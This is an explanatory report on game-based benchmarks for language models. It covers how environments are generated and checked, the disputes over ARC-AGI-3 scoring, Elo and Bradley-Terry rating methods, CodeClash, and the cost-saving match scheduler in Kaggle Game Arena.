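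After the first round, authors saw how the other models had played and could revise each environment once, but had to keep the same task and action limit. Without hints, the players' average success rate fell from 84.9% before the revisions to 78.5% after. The strongest player, Claude Opus 5, failed at least once in only ten of the 90 environments, so the benchmark was already fairly easy for the best models when it came out.

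The nine authors also had similar ideas. Eight of them used rules based on whether a number is odd or even, without being asked to. Their ninety environments are therefore probably less varied than one would expect from nine authors.

Jin and colleagues investigated every instance that all nine models had failed either with or without the hint. Three of the 360 instances fit this description, and two AI auditors and a manual review judged all three invalid. The auditors had found a winning sequence of actions for each one, so an instance can be solvable but still unfair. For example, a win might depend on a deadline that the player never sees. The audit would miss any faulty instance that at least one model passed in each condition, so the real number of faults may be higher.

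### Human games adapted by models

Models that invent games freely may produce games that nobody would want to play. Ying and colleagues avoided this in AI GameStore by starting from successful games. They collected the top 100 games in each of five App Store categories in 15 countries (7,500 chart entries) and added 500 independent games from Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then judged whether each game could be played in a few minutes, written in JavaScript and scored numerically. The team selected 100 games.

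Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the new versions. A language model also wrote scripts that tried different actions and checked for bugs, and each game had to pass these tests before a person helped correct it. The team repaired faulty games instead of discarding them. The specification required several increasingly difficult levels and enough lives for players to learn from their mistakes.

The other checks came from human players, who rated the games 59 out of 100 for challenge and 52 for fun on average, so the games were neither trivial nor unplayable. The games are less varied than the list of 14 genres suggests. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average game needs 0.2 for memory, 0.5 for social reasoning and just under 1 for planning, because action and casual games dominate the charts. Choosing popular games makes the suite representative of what people download, but a designer who wants to test planning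 would need to choose games that require it.

Seven models played the games, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. People and models both had two minutes of game time, but the software paused the game every second to give the models time to respond. The best model reached about 8.5% of the median human score, and all the models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games. The models did little better in puzzles and turn-based games, so slow reactions don't explain the low scores. Much stronger models have since replaced these.

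The 8.5% is a geometric mean, which gives failures a lot of weight. Ying and colleagues counted any score below 1% of the human median as 1%. Suppose a model scores 30% of the human median in 65 games and zero in the other 35. Its ordinary average is about 20%, but its geometric mean is only 9%. If zeros counted as 0.1% instead, the geometric mean of the same scores would fall to 4%. The gap between models and people is large, but its exact size depends on the minimum score used.

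People can make games harder or simply different by suggesting new rules for a model to add. Two students tried this on 30 of the games between them. In one game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a single platform. In the variant, the cat can chase the mouse anywhere but only notices what is in its line of sight, so the player has to think about what the cat can see. Ying and colleagues did not test models on the variants, so it is unclear how much harder they are.

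### Games built from encyclopedia rules

Existing rules are another source of games that people have already tried out. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) generated 360 games from Wikipedia articles. They used the games to compare search algorithms, but a test suite for language models could use the same process.

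They collected articles from 13 categories, including traditional board games, card games and dice games, and scored each article on six criteria:

| Criterion | What the article must make clear |
|---|---|
| State | The board, pieces, cards and what each player can see |
| Turns | Who acts when, including dice rolls and passes |
| Legal moves | What a player may do in every position |
| Interaction | How players capture, block, bid or bluff |
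| Ending | When the game stops and what each player scores |
| Clarity | Enough detail to write the code without asking anyone |

An article had to score at least 4 out of 5 on all six criteria. The team compared the texts to remove duplicates, and kept related games only if they differed in something that affects play, such as the number of players or the card values. A language model then wrote each game in C++. If the code didn't compile, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to 100 times. Li, Schultz and colleagues kept 360 games but don't report how many candidates failed.

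Even rules that pass all six criteria can leave out something that a program needs. One of the 360 games is Achi, a two-player game on a 3×3 board with four pieces each. After placing their pieces, the players take turns sliding one into the empty point. The first to get three in a row wins, and a player who can't move loses. But from some positions, six slides can bring back the same position, and the rules don't prevent the players from repeating this forever. The program therefore needs a limit on moves, and someone has to decide what happens when a game reaches it.

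Li, Schultz and colleagues tested their process on 38 games that already had reliable human-written code, such as chess, Hex and backgammon. They gave the model only the Wikipedia rules. They then ran 10,000 games and compared the legal moves in every position with those of the human-written version. They also checked game length, whether every game ended and whether the scoring was correct. All 38 games passed these checks.

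This is the most thorough check of generated code among these projects, but it probably overstates how reliable the other games are. Language models have seen much more code for chess and Connect Four than for the Austrian card game Dreierschnapsen. Hidden information also appears in 46% of the 360 new games, but in only two of the eleven calibration games that the paper names. The rules of these games are public, so language models may already know them. Changing a rule in each game would make recall less useful, but the changed version would need testing again.

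### Whether generation prevents saturation

Verma and colleagues suggest that gg-bench may be "future-proof", because a stronger model can write new games when the old ones become too easy. To test this, they repeated the process with GPT-4o, a weaker model than o1. Only ten of GPT-4o's 1,000 games passed the filters, compared with 126 of o1's, and eight of the ten were almost the same as tic-tac-toe. The stronger model therefore produced more working games and more variety. The comparison did not measure whether its games were harder to win, which is what matters for saturation.

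Jin and colleagues likewise argue that the difficulty ceiling of their benchmark rises with the strongest model writing its environments. However, the models that wrote the hardest environments, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, ranked only third, seventh and fourth as players. If new models improve faster at playing than at writing environments, scores will rise even though each one adds its own environments.

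A model's playing strength does not strictly limit the difficulty of the games it can write. For instance, o1 won only 36% of its episodes in games it had written. Making a hard problem is often easier than solving one. Anyone can scramble a sliding puzzle, for example. The same is true of tasks that require finding information. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate office tasks, many of which were hard for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

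In Noronha and colleagues' method, the generator first plans which facts lead to the right answer, which misleading records to include and how to word the question. It then builds the files and tables that the agent will search. In one task, a manager asks whether suppliers are "hitting the mark". The agent has to work out that this refers to on-time delivery, find the right target among similar ones, and read beyond the first page of results. Noronha and colleagues say that tasks written in a single pass often seem hard because of their complicated wording, but a similar model can easily do them.

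The system can adjust how many steps a task requires, how much the question leaves out and how many misleading records there are. At low settings, 10% of the tasks were hard for Opus 4.6, meaning it averaged below 0.30 over eight attempts at each. At higher settings, the share was 39%, compared with 21.5% for tasks written by human experts. The system can also use a model's results to make a type of task easier if the model succeeds less than 30% of the time, and harder if it succeeds more than 80% of the time.

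Some tasks seemed hard only because they were broken. Before repairs, about 200 of the 350 tasks at the higher settings (57%) were hard. After three rounds of repairs, 280 tasks remained and about 109 were hard, while the number of easy tasks rose from 105 to about 143. A maintainer who chose the generated tasks with the lowest scores would have selected many of the faulty ones.

Checking generated tasks can limit their difficulty more than generating them does. gg-bench keeps only games in which one trained program can beat another, so it discards any game that programs can't learn with its training method. Jin and colleagues review the instances that every model fails, which is practical with only three, but a much harder benchmark would have far more. Starting from a known solution helps because the solution is evidence that the task is possible, even if no current model can do it. However,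 it doesn't show whether the player has enough information. In their survey of environment engineering, Li and colleagues find that methods for checking correctness are much better developed than those for measuring variety, complexity or realism.

Models can also learn a whole family of generated games. Developers already train models on automatically built environments, and anyone with a public generator can make as many practice games as they like. Jin and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.8-27B on four sets of 200 environments, each set by a different author. The copies' average scores on five other benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 2.0 points. These benchmarks lie outside the family, so a model might improve much more on new environments by the same author. A developer could measure this by training a copy of a model on one generator's games, then testing it on new games from that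 generator and from a different one. If scores rise only on games from the first generator, that generator now tests skill at its own style of game.

The best scores can also approach the maximum on hand-made games, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, even though every game in it had to differ from the others. When strong models do well at every difficulty setting of a generator, more games from it will only confirm the result, so the maintainer needs to add new kinds of rules. A sliding-puzzle generator reaches this point as soon as a model learns to solve the puzzle one row at a time.

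## Choosing what performance is scored against

A result such as "won 60% of its games" or "finished in 40 moves" means little without another player's result to compare it with. A suite can compare models with people, with computer players of known strength (reference opponents), or with each other.

| Yardstick | What a score means | What keeping it current takes | What happens as models improve |
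|---|---|---|---|
| People | Performance relative to tested people | New participants for every new or changed game | Models pass the people and reach the top of the scale |
| Reference opponents | Strength against a known player | Finding and rating stronger opponents | Models win every game |
| Other models | Position within a pool | Matches for every new model | Ratings still separate models, but have no fixed meaning |

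### How ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people

ARC-AGI-3's score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed when they first saw the game. Only actions in the game count, so the amount of reasoning a model does between them doesn't directly affect its score.

Each level has its own human baseline, h. The testers who completed the level are ranked by their number of actions, and the baseline is the middle person's count, or the slower of the two middle people's if the number is even. If the model completes the level in a actions, its level score is

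S = (h / a)²

A level the model doesn't complete scores 0. Later levels have more weight, because luck plays a larger part in the easy early ones. For a game with n levels,

Game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The game score also can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The final result is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each, and a model completes three of them:

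| Level | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.0000 |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 2 | 0.5000 |
| 3 | 40 | 6.25% | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | Not completed | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The game score is 1.6875/15, or 11.25%. The cap for three completed levels is 6/15, or 40%, so it doesn't lower the score here. A model that completed all five levels in 30 actions each would get almost the same score, 11.1%, even though it can finish the game and the first model can't. A suite that uses this formula should therefore publish the number of completed levels next to the score.

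A model that beats the baseline can score more than 100% on a level, but ARC Prize has published two different limits. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of 132%. The paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, as does the current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*.

The choice of maximum per level can change a strong model's score a lot. If a model takes 8 actions on each of the first four levels in the example and 20 on the last, it scores 85% with a maximum of 115% per level and 96.5% with a maximum of 132%. Anyone who reimplements the score should check a case like this against an official result.

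To save money, the foundation also stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. This can greatly lower the model's score, because it has to complete each level to reach the next. Suppose a model needs 60 actions to work out the rules on level 1, then matches the baseline on the other four levels. It would score 93.5% without the limit, but 0% if the limit ended its game on level 1. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible because a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%, but this accounts only for the level where the model is stopped.

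### The dispute over squaring and the baseline

The designers square the ratio because they think a plain ratio gives inefficient play too much credit. A plain ratio would give half credit to a model that needs twice as many actions as a person, and they want a clearer gap between near-human play and much worse play. They took the idea of scoring both completion and efficiency from a measure used in robot navigation.

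momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a critique posted under a pseudonym, objects that the formula punishes below-human performance "quadratically for no reason" and is most informative only near human level. The second point follows from the arithmetic. A model that improves from ten times the baseline to five times gains 3 points on a level, while one that improves from twice the baseline to matching it gains 75. The four leading models in the launch results all scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, which said little about how they differed.

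Although squaring is meant to discourage inefficient play, it can also move a model that was extremely inefficient on one level into first place. Suppose two equally weighted levels each have a baseline of 10 actions. Model A needs 10 actions on the first level and 100 on the second, while Model B needs 15 on both. With plain ratios, Model B leads by 66.7% to 55%. With squaring, Model A leads by 50.5% to 44.4%.

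The other objection concerns the human baseline, which at launch was the second-best of ten testers. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned that human and machine scores were not on the same scale, because the humans' "100%" meant only that people could solve the tasks, while the models' scores measured efficiency against a very good tester. The foundation switched to the median in April 2026. momom2, writing after the change, still considers the baseline noisy and roughly estimates that an average person would score between 40% and 80%.

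ARC Prize replies that the median reflects more typical play and reduces the effect of a single lucky run. It says that the new baseline and a higher cap together raised scores by only about half a percentage point. Using the median addresses the complaint about luck better than the complaint about typical people, because the median includes only testers who completed the level. In the public game ka59, three of ten people finished the last level, so the median is the second-best result of the ten, the same as under the old rule.

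With so few people, the baseline is bound to be noisy, and squaring amplifies the noise. If a baseline is 20% too low, a model's score on that level falls by 36%. The simplest remedy would be to score each tester with the same formula and publish the distribution. *ARC-AGI-3* does this for one game, re86. Others could do it for the rest, because the foundation has released 342 recordings of people playing the public games.

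### What happens when models overtake people

A human baseline is expensive to measure, but while the games stay the same, new models can be scored against it without new testers. Adding a game requires new testers, and at the fees estimated earlier for ARC-AGI-3, ten attempts at one game cost roughly $190 to $240 before bonuses and staff. The foundation also needs different people each time it retests a game, because the baseline measures first attempts.

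Changes to existing games can also make a baseline outdated. ARC Prize's release notes list new versions of 15 public games alongside the change of baseline. Replaying the old human recordings on a new version is an easy first check. If they no longer work, or if a much shorter solution has appeared, the level needs new testers.

The larger problem is that models improve faster than people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average and scored 98.6%. Before launch, the foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

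A later model could use half as many actions as Astra and score almost no higher, because Astra is already past the cap on most levels. The raw action counts would still show the difference. Maintainers could also switch to a stricter reference, such as the best first attempt by any tester or the shortest known solution, both of which the foundation already records. Suppose the human baseline is 40 actions, the shortest solution takes 12, and two models take 20 and 16. Both models reach the cap when scored against the human baseline, but score 60% and 75% against the shortest solution. Nobody should expect 100% against the shortest solution, because a first-time player has to explore.

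### Scripted, adjustable and trained opponents

The simplest reference opponent is a script that picks a legal move at random. In *LLM CHESS*, each of 44 models played 30 games against such a script. Only models with reasoning abilities scored above 50%, counting a draw as half a win, and the best scored at least 90%. The researchers used these games to screen for models that could finish a game reliably enough to be worth testing against an engine.

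An engine with adjustable strength covers a much wider range. *LLM CHESS* used Dragon 1, whose 25 skill levels start at a rating of about 250 on the website chess.com and rise by about 125 each. Ratings like these use the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players gives their expected score, meaning wins plus half the draws as a share of all games. For a player rated R against an opponent rated Q, it is

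Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

A player with a 63-point rating lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−63/400)), or about 59%. To rate a model, the researchers keep the engine's ratings fixed and find the rating R at which the model's expected scores add up to its actual score. The strongest model in that study, o3 at low reasoning effort, was rated about 758.

The third kind of opponent learns the game from data or practice. *ChessArena* includes Maia-1100, a chess neural network that plays at about the level of an average online player. New games have no ready-made engines, so gg-bench trained its own opponents by self-play.

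A maintainer should choose an opponent close to the models in strength. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), every language model lost every game to the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish, so the researchers could not report a rating on Stockfish's scale. They could still use Stockfish at full strength to judge and compare the models' moves. *LLM CHESS* similarly counts blunders, which are moves that reduce the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves and o4-mini at medium effort on 4.2%.

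### Why a beaten opponent has to be replaced

When a model wins every game against an opponent, the results can't show how much stronger it is. The equation for R has no finite solution because the expected score never reaches 100%. The estimate becomes imprecise well before that point. After 30 games against an equal opponent, the 95% margin of error is about ±124 Elo points. Against an opponent 600 points weaker, it is about ±360, and reducing it to ±124 would take more than eight times as many games. Even then, further wins would mostly confirm that the model is much stronger.

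Tricks that a better player would punish can also work against a weak opponent. In chess, Scholar's Mate, an early queen attack, can win in four moves, but only if the opponent misses an obvious threat. A random player usually misses it, while a competent one defends and gains time by attacking the queen. If an opponent always makes the same move in the same position, a model could win repeatedly by memorising one winning game.

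Lower levels of the Stockfish engine still search deeply but deliberately choose worse moves more often, according to *Mixture of Masters* (2026). A model could therefore play safely and wait for a blunder, which would work less well against a person of the same rating. One way to check for this is to test models against two opponents with similar ratings but different styles, such as a weakened engine and a network like Maia. A large difference between the resulting ratings would suggest that a model depends on one opponent's mistakes.

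How to upgrade an opponent depends on its type. A scripted player needs better rules, an engine needs a higher skill level or more thinking time, and a trained player needs more training or a stronger copy saved from the original run. The new opponent must play the old ones from both seats to get a rating on the same scale. The models then play the new opponent, which at 30 games each would take 1,170 games for a pool of 39. If the old opponent is too weak only for the five strongest models, 150 games may be enough.

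Skill levels are a poor substitute for this calibration. *Mixture of Masters* gives Stockfish ratings of about 1,320 at level 0, 1,468 at level 1, 2,204 at level 5 and at least 3,200 at level 20. The first five steps add an average of about 177 points each, and the last fifteen add at least 66. The ratings also vary with the engine's version, hardware and time limit, so moving the suite to a faster computer may accidentally make the opponent stronger. Dragon's ratings come from a different pool of players, so o3's 758 isn't directly comparable with Stockfish's 1,320.

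### Ratings from matches between models

The Bradley–Terry model makes it possible to rate models without any opponent of known strength. It gives each player i a positive strength γᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 in 75% of games. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the results, so two models can get comparable ratings even if they have never played each other, as long as a chain of matches connects them. Elo ratings put strength, γ, on a logarithmic scale, with R = 400 × log₁₀ γ. The 63-point lead in the earlier example corresponds to a strength ratio of about 1.44.

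Chess organisations usually update ratings after each game because people's strength changes over time. A fixed version of a language model keeps the same strength, so Plomecka and colleagues fit Game Arena's ratings to all the results at once. The order of the matches therefore doesn't affect the ratings.

These ratings can keep separating models as they improve, because their opponents improve too. The ratings have no maximum unless the game itself imposes one, for instance because perfect players always draw. But the results determine only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every model's rating changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Game Arena's first release gives the weakest model a rating of 0, which doesn't mean that it has no ability. If every model improved equally, their ratings would all stay the same.

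Engines can also play thousands of games for very little money, while in a match between two language models, whoever runs the suite has to pay for both players' moves. Providers can also withdraw old models, which then can't play newcomers.

### CodeClash: a leader that lost every round to a human's program

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's position in a pool can be a poor measure of its absolute ability. Models write programs that play for them in six arenas, including poker, tank combat in RoboCode and a survival game called BattleSnake. In each round, a model has up to 30 turns to edit its code, then the programs compete and each model receives the logs. The only memory a model keeps between rounds is what it writes in its own files.

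Eight models formed 28 pairs, and each pair played ten tournaments in each of six arenas, for a total of 1,680 tournaments. Each tournament had 15 rounds, making 25,200 rounds in all. The tournaments averaged 75 minutes each and took about 2,100 hours in total. Yang and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to the share of tournaments each model won. When they resampled the results to check the ranking, more than 98% of pairs stayed in the same order.

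| Model | Overall | Poker | Core War | RobotRumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1248 | 1641 | 1423 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1599 | 1199 | 1293 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1277 | 1348 | 1309 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 1429 | 926 | 1092 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 978 | 1043 | 1044 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first overall and won 69.9% of its tournaments, but it lost every round against an expert human's program. The ratings would not have revealed this, and such a complete loss doesn't show how large the gap was. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

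Yang and colleagues compared models with human-written programs by building ladders of 58 programs for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. A model has to beat each program over seven rounds, including the last, before it meets the next. Testing against these reference opponents costs less than playing models against each other because only one side needs a language model. No model finished either ladder.

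The ladder ranks are easy to misread. The paper calls GPT-5 mini's results, rank 57 of 58 and rank 260 of 264, the best, but GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of the eight models. If rank 1 is the strongest program, GPT-5 mini beat only the weakest few programs. The four models with published ranks would then be in nearly the same order on the Core War ladder as in the Core War ratings, with only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 swapped. This reading also fits the paper's conclusion that a substantial gap remains. Any suite with a ladder should state whether rank 1 is the strongest or the weakest program.

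CodeClash also tested whether models recover after losing a round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the round after a loss less than a third of the time, compared with 71% of rounds overall. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to rethink a failed strategy. But part of the drop must come from the opponents, since a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong one. Comparing results before and after a loss against the same opponent would separate the effect of opponent strength from a failure to adapt.

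### Draws and circular results

Most rating systems, including Game Arena's, count a draw as half a win and half a loss. This gives a sensible rating but can misstate its uncertainty. Suppose model A wins 18 of 100 games against B and draws the other 82, while model C wins 59 of 100 against D and loses 41. A and C both score 59%, so they lead their opponents by about 63 rating points. But A never lost, and its 95% margin of error is about ±27 points, compared with ±69 for C. A formula that allows only for wins and losses would give A a margin of ±69 too. Estimating the margin by resampling the actual games avoids this mistake.

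Circular results are more serious, because a single rating can't represent them. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%, with each pair playing the same number of games. The Bradley–Terry model then gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every match, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

The ratings then depend on who else is in the pool. If somebody adds a second model that plays exactly like B, A gains another opponent it usually beats and C gains another it usually loses to. In a new round-robin, where every player meets every other equally often, A ends up about 70 points ahead of C. That gap predicts that A will win 60% of its games against C, but A wins 30%. Adding several versions of one developer's model to a pool could have this effect.

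Maintainers can find such cases by comparing the predicted and actual results for every pair. If the differences are larger than chance would explain, they should publish the table of individual matchups along with the ratings. Averaging over several games can hide the problem, since one model may be better at poker and another at Core War without any circular results within either game. Contests with more than two players also need another method. For six-player Core War, Yang and colleagues used TrueSkill, a rating system that handles several players in one match.

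### Putting fixed players in the pool

A suite can give its ratings a more stable meaning by including reference opponents in the same tournament. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), language models play chess in a league with Stockfish set to several strengths, which produces internal ratings. The researchers then fit a line between Stockfish's internal and published ratings, and use it to convert the models' ratings to the published scale.

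For example, suppose two versions of Stockfish have internal ratings of 1,000 and 1,400 and published ratings of 1,500 and 2,100. A straight line through these two points would convert a model's internal rating of 1,200 to 1,800. It would also convert an internal rating of 400 to 600, but this would be little more than a guess, because no reference opponent is near that level. The reference opponents should therefore cover the whole range of the pool, and the maintainer needs to add a stronger one before the best model wins every game.

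## Adding new models without replaying every match

Ratings from matches between models can keep up as models improve, but a new model has to play before it gets a rating. In a round-robin, n models form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which grows roughly with the square of n. The 39 models on Kaggle Game Arena form 741 pairs per game. At 40 episodes per pair, adding a game takes 29,640 episodes, and adding a fortieth model takes 39 × 40 = 1,560 episodes in each game.

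### What a full round-robin costs

Game Arena started with full round-robins. When it launched in August 2025, Google announced more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. The later poker round-robin by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues took 900,000 hands for ten models. With the same number of hands per pair, 39 models would take 14.8 million hands.

Plomecka and colleagues calculated the cost of Game Arena's episodes from providers' prices per token. If every pair played its maximum number of episodes, an episode would cost an average of $35.51 in poker and $3.64 in the other nine games. Poker costs more because each episode lasts 100 hands and calls each model about 258 times.

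| Addition | Episodes | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| A new game for 39 models, at 40 episodes per pair | 29,640 | $108,000 |
| A fortieth model in one such game | 1,560 | $5,700 |
| A fortieth model in the nine games other than poker | 17,160 | $62,000 |
| The same model in poker, against 28 opponents | 5,600 | $199,000 |

The third row is more than nine times the second because Four in a Row and Bargaining are capped at 80 episodes per pair. Costs also vary widely between games. An episode of Bargaining costs about $0.58 and a game of chess about $8.06, so adding a new game could cost from $17,000 to $239,000 at 40 episodes per pair.

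Playing a fixed number of episodes per pair also spends much of this money on predictable matches. If the stronger model wins with probability p, the information one game gives about the rating difference is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so one even game is as informative as about 25 lopsided ones. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues recognised this problem and said a next step would be a scheduler that favours uncertain matches.

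### How Game Arena's scheduler works

The scheduler that Plomecka and colleagues describe runs about every four minutes, separately for each game. It treats "A moves first" and "B moves first" as two ordered pairs, each with its own target number of episodes, T. The target is 20 in most games, 40 in Four in a Row and Bargaining, and 100 in poker. Each pair of models plays in both orders, so the caps per pair are 40, 80 and 200 episodes.

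The scheduler first fits a Bradley–Terry model to the game's completed episodes. A small penalty on extreme strengths keeps the estimates finite even if a language model has won every episode.

It then calculates how confident it is about which model in each pair is stronger. If d is the size of the gap between their estimated strengths and s is the standard error of that gap, the confidence is

q = Φ(d / s)

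where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 80 Elo points with a standard error of 39 gives d/s = 2.05 and q = 0.98. Two models with equal estimates have a confidence of 0.5, and the scheduler uses the same value for a pair that has not yet completed an episode.

The standard error s is computed from the fit's covariance matrix C as s² = Cᵢᵢ + Cⱼⱼ − 2Cᵢⱼ. The first two terms are the uncertainty in each model's strength, and the last removes the uncertainty they share. Results against other opponents therefore also affect the standard error. If model X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, the scheduler needs fewer games between X and Z to show with confidence that X is stronger.

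Once the confidence exceeds 0.95, a cubic rule lowers the target:

x = (q − 0.95) / 0.05

New target = (1 − x³) × T, rounded down

For a confidence of 0.98 and a target of 100, x is 0.6 and x³ is 0.216. The new target is 0.784 × 100, or 78 episodes after rounding down. The scheduler subtracts the episodes it has already allocated, including unfinished ones, and requests only the rest. It requests 18 more if it has allocated 60, and none if it has allocated 78 or more.

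| Confidence q | Lead divided by standard error | Target if T = 20 | Target if T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or less | 1.64 or less | 20 | 100 |
| 0.97 | 1.88 | 18 | 93 |
| 0.98 | 2.05 | 15 | 78 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 9 | 48 |
| 0.995 | 2.58 | 5 | 27 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1 | 5 |

Cubing x delays the cut in the target. A linear rule would already have reduced it from 100 to 40 at a confidence of 0.98. If later results reduce the confidence, the target rises again and the pair resumes play.

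When a pair plays an episode from a random seed, the scheduler also requests a second episode from the same seed with the seats reversed, even if the pair's target has fallen in the meantime. A new model has no results, so it starts with the full target against every opponent, and the targets fall as its results come in.

### How much it saved

By 11 November 2026, the 39 models had played 147,015 episodes at a cost of $1.438 million. Playing the same pairs to their caps would have taken 384,200 episodes and $3.807 million. The scheduler saved 61.7% of the episodes and 62.2% of the cost.

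| Game | Cap per pair | Episodes played | Episodes saved | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | 80 | 15,256 | 72.7% | $55,000 |
| Chess | 40 | 8,838 | 68.9% | $73,000 |
| Poker | 200 | 29,932 | 60.4% | $1,042,000 |
| Dots and Boxes | 40 | 12,020 | 57.7% | $85,000 |
| Bargaining | 80 | 28,326 | 50.5% | $16,000 |
| All ten games | | 147,015 | 61.7% | $1,438,000 |

Pairs of models within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of their caps, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%. Savings therefore tend to be smaller in games where the models are close in strength. Ratings span only 317 points in Bargaining, compared with 1,648 in chess.

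Poker took 72.5% of the spending, although it has a tenth of the weight in the overall ranking. The scheduler can't correct this imbalance because it handles each game separately. Plomecka and colleagues found that the same four models stayed in the top four when any one game, including poker, was left out. A maintainer with less money could therefore start by lowering poker's cap, which would still provide some evidence about play with hidden cards.

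The scheduler also made it cheaper to add models. When 16 models joined the first 23, they played 81,636 episodes instead of 223,160, which cut episodes by 63.4% and saved $1.17 million. The nine games other than poker cost about $14,400 per new model. Five of the 16 also played poker, at about $82,000 each.

Most of the older results stayed in use. Fifteen of the first 23 models had not changed, and the scheduler requested only 2,081 more episodes between existing pairs, for $11,700. Only two of the 105 pairs among these 15 models changed order in the overall ranking. The other eight models needed 34,725 new episodes because their harness had changed.

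All these savings are relative to caps that Plomecka and colleagues chose. Running 15 episodes for every pair instead of 40 would also save more than 60%. The scheduler is worth its complexity only if it produces a better ranking than the same number of episodes spread evenly across pairs.

### Checking the ranking against complete tournaments

Plomecka and colleagues made this comparison with an earlier chess tournament, in which each of the 153 pairs of 18 models had played 40 games. Whenever the scheduler requested a match, they gave it the next recorded result for that pair. They repeated this 200 times, shuffling the games each time. On average, the scheduler needed 1,462 of the 6,120 games.

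| Compared with the full tournament | Scheduler | Same number of games, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.9965 | 0.9926 |
| Pairs in a different order | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Replays with the same top five models | 100% | 54.5% |
| Typical difference in rating | 36.2 points | 34.1 points |

Spreading games evenly across pairs took 60% of the tournament, or about 3,700 games, to match the scheduler's ranking. However, the scheduler's ratings were no closer to the full tournament's than those from an even spread. The scheduler stops running games for a pair once the results show which model is stronger, so it doesn't measure the gap between them precisely. A suite that needs accurate gaps as well as the right order should set a minimum number of episodes for every pair.

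The scheduler did not reliably reproduce first place either. It put the full tournament's second-placed model first in 77.5% of the replays, compared with 47.0% for an even spread. This may not be a mistake, because the top two were only 6.7 points apart in the full tournament, with a 95% interval from −62 to +67.

Chess is a favourable test because the models' ratings are so far apart. Plomecka and colleagues therefore also simulated tournaments in which they knew every player's true strength. In one set, the players were closely matched, as in poker, and each pair could play at most 100 episodes. The scheduler saved 70.3% of the episodes, and its ranking correlated with the true ranking at 0.9905, compared with 0.9944 for a full round-robin.

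In the main simulations, the share of episodes saved grew from 61.6% with ten models to 76.3% with 50, because models in larger pools have more opponents in common. With 50 models, the scheduler used 11,625 episodes instead of 49,000. It put about 29 of the 1,225 pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 17 for the full round-robin. The extra errors seem acceptable given that the scheduler skipped about three quarters of the episodes. But the simulated results came from a Bradley–Terry model, which the scheduler also assumes, so they don't show how the scheduler handles circular results.

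The scheduler slows the growth in the number of episodes needed per new model but doesn't stop it. In these simulations, going from 10 to 20 models took 170 episodes per added model, where a full round-robin would have taken 580. Going from 40 to 50 took 380 instead of 1,780. If a maintainer never retires models, each new one will therefore take more episodes to add.

### Combining ten games into one ranking

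Game Arena's Unified Leaderboard converts every episode to a win, draw or loss and fits one Bradley–Terry model to all ten games. An episode of a game with N episodes gets weight 1/N, so every game has the same total weight. Bargaining has 3.2 times as many episodes as chess, so one chess game counts as much as 3.2 Bargaining episodes.

Using only wins, draws and losses makes very different games comparable, but it discards the size of each victory, which matters most in poker. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' tournament, Grok 4 won the third-most chips of ten models but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It made much of its profit from a few weak opponents, so a ranking based on wins would place it lower.

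These were the leaders on 11 November 2026. The cost per turn is an average that gives every game equal weight.

| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416–432 | 27.7¢ |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354–368 | 7.2¢ |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349–364 | 13.2¢ |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306–321 | 14.2¢ |
| 5 | GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277–290 | 24.8¢ |
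| 6 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 278 | 272–285 | 2.4¢ |

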